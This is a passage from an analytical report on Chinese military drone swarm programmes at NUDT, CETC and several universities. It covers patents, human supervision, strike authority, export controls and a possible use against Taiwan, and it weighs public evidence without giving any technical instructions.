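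Some Atlas drones carry sensors for electronic reconnaissance, some carry munitions and some relay radio messages, and the operator can sort them into groups for a mission. This division of labour is more conventional than in NUDT's January test, where each drone could reportedly switch between reconnaissance, diversion and strike. Software can change a drone's task in flight, but it can't add a warhead. To take on every role, each NUDT drone would have to carry both a sensor and an explosive charge, which adds weight and cost. If the drones don't all carry both, the switching has limits that the broadcast didn't mention.

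CETC's engineers also claim that their drones can finish a mission together "even with zero signal". Seth Hosford, writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, gives this some credence because Chinese civilian firms have made similar claims about autonomous swarms. Those claims are weak support, since they are also untested and the firms have products to sell.

In the September 2026 article that Liang reported, CETC researchers wrote that people are easily impressed by hundreds of drones flying together, but that this does not make a swarm effective in combat. They proposed judging a swarm on five abilities, including survivability, situational awareness, planning and carrying out the mission. CETC has an interest in playing down swarm size, since its own system manages fewer drones per command vehicle than NUDT claimed for one soldier. The standard is still sensible,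 and the public evidence from NUDT's January test does not meet it.

The two programmes may also be less separate than their broadcasts suggest. If Swarm I came from CETC, as seems likely, NUDT was running its software on a CETC launcher, and the two organisations were partners in that test.

### Universities and other military institutes

Several civilian universities with close ties to the defence industry also work on swarms, including Beihang University in Beijing and Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. Both belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities run by China's industry ministry rather than the armed forces.

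Northwestern Polytechnical University, not NUDT, developed HG-STR, a targeting algorithm that attracted attention in June 2026. SOFX's *China Unveils AI Drone Swarm Algorithm* (2026) names Zhang Dong of the university's School of Astronautics as the team leader. The two universities' work is easy to confuse because NUDT had claimed in January that its own drones could work through jamming, and because DroneXL (2026) illustrated its HG-STR article with a file photograph of an unrelated fixed-wing swarm. Zhang's team published simulation results, whereas NUDT's January claim concerned a test with real aircraft.

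Other institutions within the PLA also work on drone swarms. In August 2023 a state documentary presented a drone swarm capable of "self-repair". Global Times' *PLA unveils 'self-repairing' drone swarm, interactive AR tech* (2023) included it among several new technologies from military academies. Li and colleagues published work on network repair two years later, but "self-repair" could describe any swarm that closes its gaps after losing aircraft, so the similar wording is weak evidence of a connection.

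### What the patents show

The best available estimate of NUDT's share of this work comes from the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), a research body of the US Air Force's Air University. In 2023 CASI searched Chinese patents for swarm inventions and classified them by purpose. PLA institutions accounted for 26 of the inventions, and NUDT for 10 of those, or 38 per cent. NUDT is therefore a major contributor, though most of the PLA's inventions came from elsewhere. The count gives equal weight to minor and major improvements.

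CASI classified none of the PLA filings as offensive. It found only one new machine-learning method among them, and that came from an institution other than NUDT. That finding is consistent with the team's hand-written formation rules of 2019. It does not support the idea that NUDT was already ahead in swarms that learn, though the team may have published such work in journals or kept it secret.

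The survey probably missed many relevant patents, because CASI searched for a single phrase. Chinese engineers use several terms for swarm work, including 集群 (a cluster), 蜂群 (a swarm of bees) and 编队 (a formation). A patent on formation control, the NUDT team's main subject, might use only 编队. Chinese patent applications also normally become public 18 months after filing, so a 2023 survey would have found few inventions from the previous year.

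Secrecy matters more when judging what the swarms are for. China handles patents on sensitive military inventions through a separate system and does not publish them. A method for keeping aircraft in formation could appear in the open database, while a method for guiding the same aircraft into a warship probably would not. The absence of offensive filings therefore does not show whether the PLA was developing offensive swarms.

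### Human supervision and central command

CASI returned to swarms in 2025 with a study of the missions PLA writers propose for them, including reconnaissance, deception, jamming and massed attack. These writers generally prefer to keep a human on the loop, as in NUDT's 2019 flights.

Much of the preference comes from the limits on an operator's time. If one operator controlled 200 drones and each needed a decision every ten minutes, the operator would have three seconds per decision. Requiring a person to approve every action would therefore cancel most of the benefit of a large swarm. Removing the person altogether would leave nobody to stop a mistaken attack, and a military that values political control has its own reasons to avoid that.

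CASI also judged that the PLA probably still commands its swarms centrally. This is compatible with NUDT's claim of distributed control, which concerns how each aircraft steers. Under central command, one headquarters or operator decides where the swarm goes and what it does there. The swarm NUDT described in its published work had both, with a single commander on the ground.

If the ground station failed, aircraft that depended on it for steering would lose their formation. The 2019 aircraft should have kept theirs, because they exchanged positions directly, but they would have received no new orders. The ground station sent queued orders one at a time, so even a mission the commander had already planned could have stopped partway.

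Dividing up tasks is a level of control between steering and command, and the evidence that NUDT's drones can do it is weaker than for steering. The published flights demonstrate distributed steering, but the evidence that the drones negotiate over tasks comes from the 2019 design and Xiang Xiaojia's statement about the January test. None of this contradicts CASI's judgement, nor does anything else NUDT has published.

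### Who may order a strike

A drone that can switch from reconnaissance to strike in seconds gains little if its operator has to wait for PLA officers to approve the strike. If the drone finds a missile launcher that is about to drive away at 50 kilometres an hour, the launcher will have moved more than 800 metres by the time a superior gives permission one minute later. With three levels of approval at a minute each, it will be 2.5 kilometres away.

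PLA officers have made a similar argument in public. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) describes at least four articles in the *People's Liberation Army Daily* since 30 July on giving frontline commanders more freedom. In one from October, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin complained that troops in recent wars had missed opportunities because they had to seek approval "level by level". They proposed that a unit's authority should widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards.

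In November, Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu, two researchers at the Air Force Research Institute, took as their model Ukraine's Delta system, which gives units shared data on targets. They say Ukrainian troops with prior authority can strike targets in their assigned area without asking again. The same rule would suit a swarm, since a commander could approve one type of target within a marked area before launch, and the drones would not need fresh permission for each attack.

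American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will allow this, according to DroneXL. Within a PLA unit, a party committee oversees major decisions and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. Even Shi and Zhao want strategic and campaign-level operations to stay under central command. A swarm attack on a single launcher might fall below that level, but an attack on an aircraft carrier almost certainly would not.

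However, a leadership that distrusts its junior officers might prefer machines, because one trusted commander could direct 200 drones without delegating anything to 200 pilots. The PLA's official line is that AI cannot replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, suggests that the armed forces may no longer be able to keep to that position. If so, automation could let senior commanders keep control while the drones handle the details. Delay would still be a problem if the commander were far away or someone jammed the link to the swarm.

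### Military purpose and civilian uses

There is strong evidence that NUDT's swarm research has a military purpose. Shen tied the project's goals to the official timetable for modernising the armed forces. A fund for equipment pre-research helped pay for the flight-control work, and Xiang and Wang supervise related topics that only military students may choose. The 2017 demonstration showed a reconnaissance mission, and by 2026 the reported roles included strike.

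Civilian science programmes also funded the research, and the papers name civilian uses for swarms. Formation control is a general technique, and the same rule moves a follower into its slot whether the aircraft carries a camera, a weather sensor or a bomb. The typhoon observation experiment reported in July 2026 is one example of a peaceful use.

These civilian uses show that others could use the methods peacefully, but they are weak evidence of why a university under the Central Military Commission developed them. Shen's statement is better evidence, although a project leader speaking to a military newspaper has strong reason to present the work as useful to the armed forces. The funding and the restricted topics also suggest a military purpose, and they do not depend on what anyone told a reporter.

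The evidence about particular weapons is much weaker. The closest the 2019 papers come to describing an attack is a flight in which three aircraft circled a target, which is equally useful for surveillance. The evidence for a strike role comes from television coverage that gives no details of a warhead or a hit. It is reasonable to conclude that the team works for the PLA and that the PLA wants swarms that can attack. It is not known whether the team has built the parts that turn a formation into a weapon, such as reliable target recognition and guidance in the final seconds.

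Elsa Kania, an American specialist in Chinese military technology, discussed swarms as part of the PLA's wider plans in her 2018 study of its unmanned aircraft. She described Chinese interest in using large numbers of cheap drones to overwhelm expensive targets such as aircraft carriers. Her study appeared before NUDT's team published its measurements, so it is a better guide to the PLA's intentions than to what the aircraft could do.

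### Export restrictions and foreign contacts

In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put NUDT on its Entity List for reasons unrelated to drones. The department said that the university had used American components to build supercomputers believed to support nuclear explosive activities. The listing means that exporters need a licence to send NUDT goods or technology covered by US export rules. Northwestern Polytechnical and Beihang had been on the list since 2001.

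The listing probably does little to slow the published swarm research. It can make advanced processors harder to obtain, but a small drone needs far less computing power than a supercomputer, and many countries make suitable parts. US export rules also generally exempt published research, so NUDT's engineers can still read international journals and publish in them.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, focuses more on people. Its tracker of Chinese universities places NUDT in its highest risk category, "very high", and its researchers have warned since 2018 about the number of PLA scientists who study abroad. Wang Xiangke's two years at the Australian National University, which began a decade before the 2019 papers, fit that pattern. There is no public evidence that Wang took anything secret home, but the institute is also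 concerned about open knowledge, because a foreign university can improve a military engineer's skills without revealing secrets.

### The Taiwan question

CNA, an American research organisation that works for the US Navy, gives the most alarmed of these readings. Its *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) concludes that the PLA is developing autonomous swarms to help with a possible invasion of Taiwan and building the ability to use them in a landing or a blockade. The study relies heavily on Chinese military writing, including work by NUDT authors on swarms in island landings, and also covers CETC's launch vehicle and its 200-drone test.

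Using swarms in a landing is militarily plausible. Troops crossing a beach are vulnerable to missiles and artillery, and a swarm could search for launchers, draw fire and attack radars before the landing craft arrive. Losing half of a drone swarm would also cost far less than losing half of a fleet of crewed aircraft. But writing about an operation is an early step towards being able to carry it out. An article on landings shows that people at the university have thought about the problem, but not that the PLA has adopted their ideas or that Shen's flights were preparation for them.

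Range is one practical obstacle. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and the Linyan of 2019 would cover only about 65 kilometres at cruising speed in its nominal hour of endurance. A swarm of such aircraft would have to launch from ships or larger aircraft near the island, and none of NUDT's published tests took place at sea. Longer-range drones would avoid this problem, but they would be bigger and more expensive, and a launcher would hold fewer of them.

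CASI's 2025 study supports a more sceptical view, as it found no public evidence that the PLA's swarm prototypes were fully operational with line units, the ordinary units that would fight a war. Atlas has appeared on television since then, but that does not show that these units have received it, trained with it and learned to repair it. China is also limited by its lack of direct experience. Its effort to learn from the war in Ukraine is the most systematic of any outside power, according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026), but it can learn only so much from a war it is not fighting.

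CNA and CASI disagree less than their different emphases suggest. CNA mainly examines what the PLA wants swarms for, while CASI addresses whether ordinary units can already use them. The PLA could be serious about using swarms against Taiwan and still be years from doing it well. Their main disagreement is over how much weight to give Chinese military writing. Analysts who treat it as an early sign of future forces will want to prepare defences now. Those who wait for evidence from units will make fewer false predictions but may get less warning, because the PLA can keep its training secret.

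The China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) has published evidence from a combat unit about a different technology, crewed fighters that work with drones. *9th Aviation Brigade Likely Validates Manned-Unmanned Teaming Combat Methods* cites a maintainer connected with a brigade in Anhui province, who says the unit helped test combat methods for the J-20 stealth fighter and its unmanned partners. CASI concludes that the air force has "likely made significant progress" in such teaming, and that combat units joined the testing as early as 2024. A fighter with a few drones is a different system from a swarm, so this is not direct evidence about NUDT's work. The public record contains no similar account of NUDT's swarm from a combat unit.
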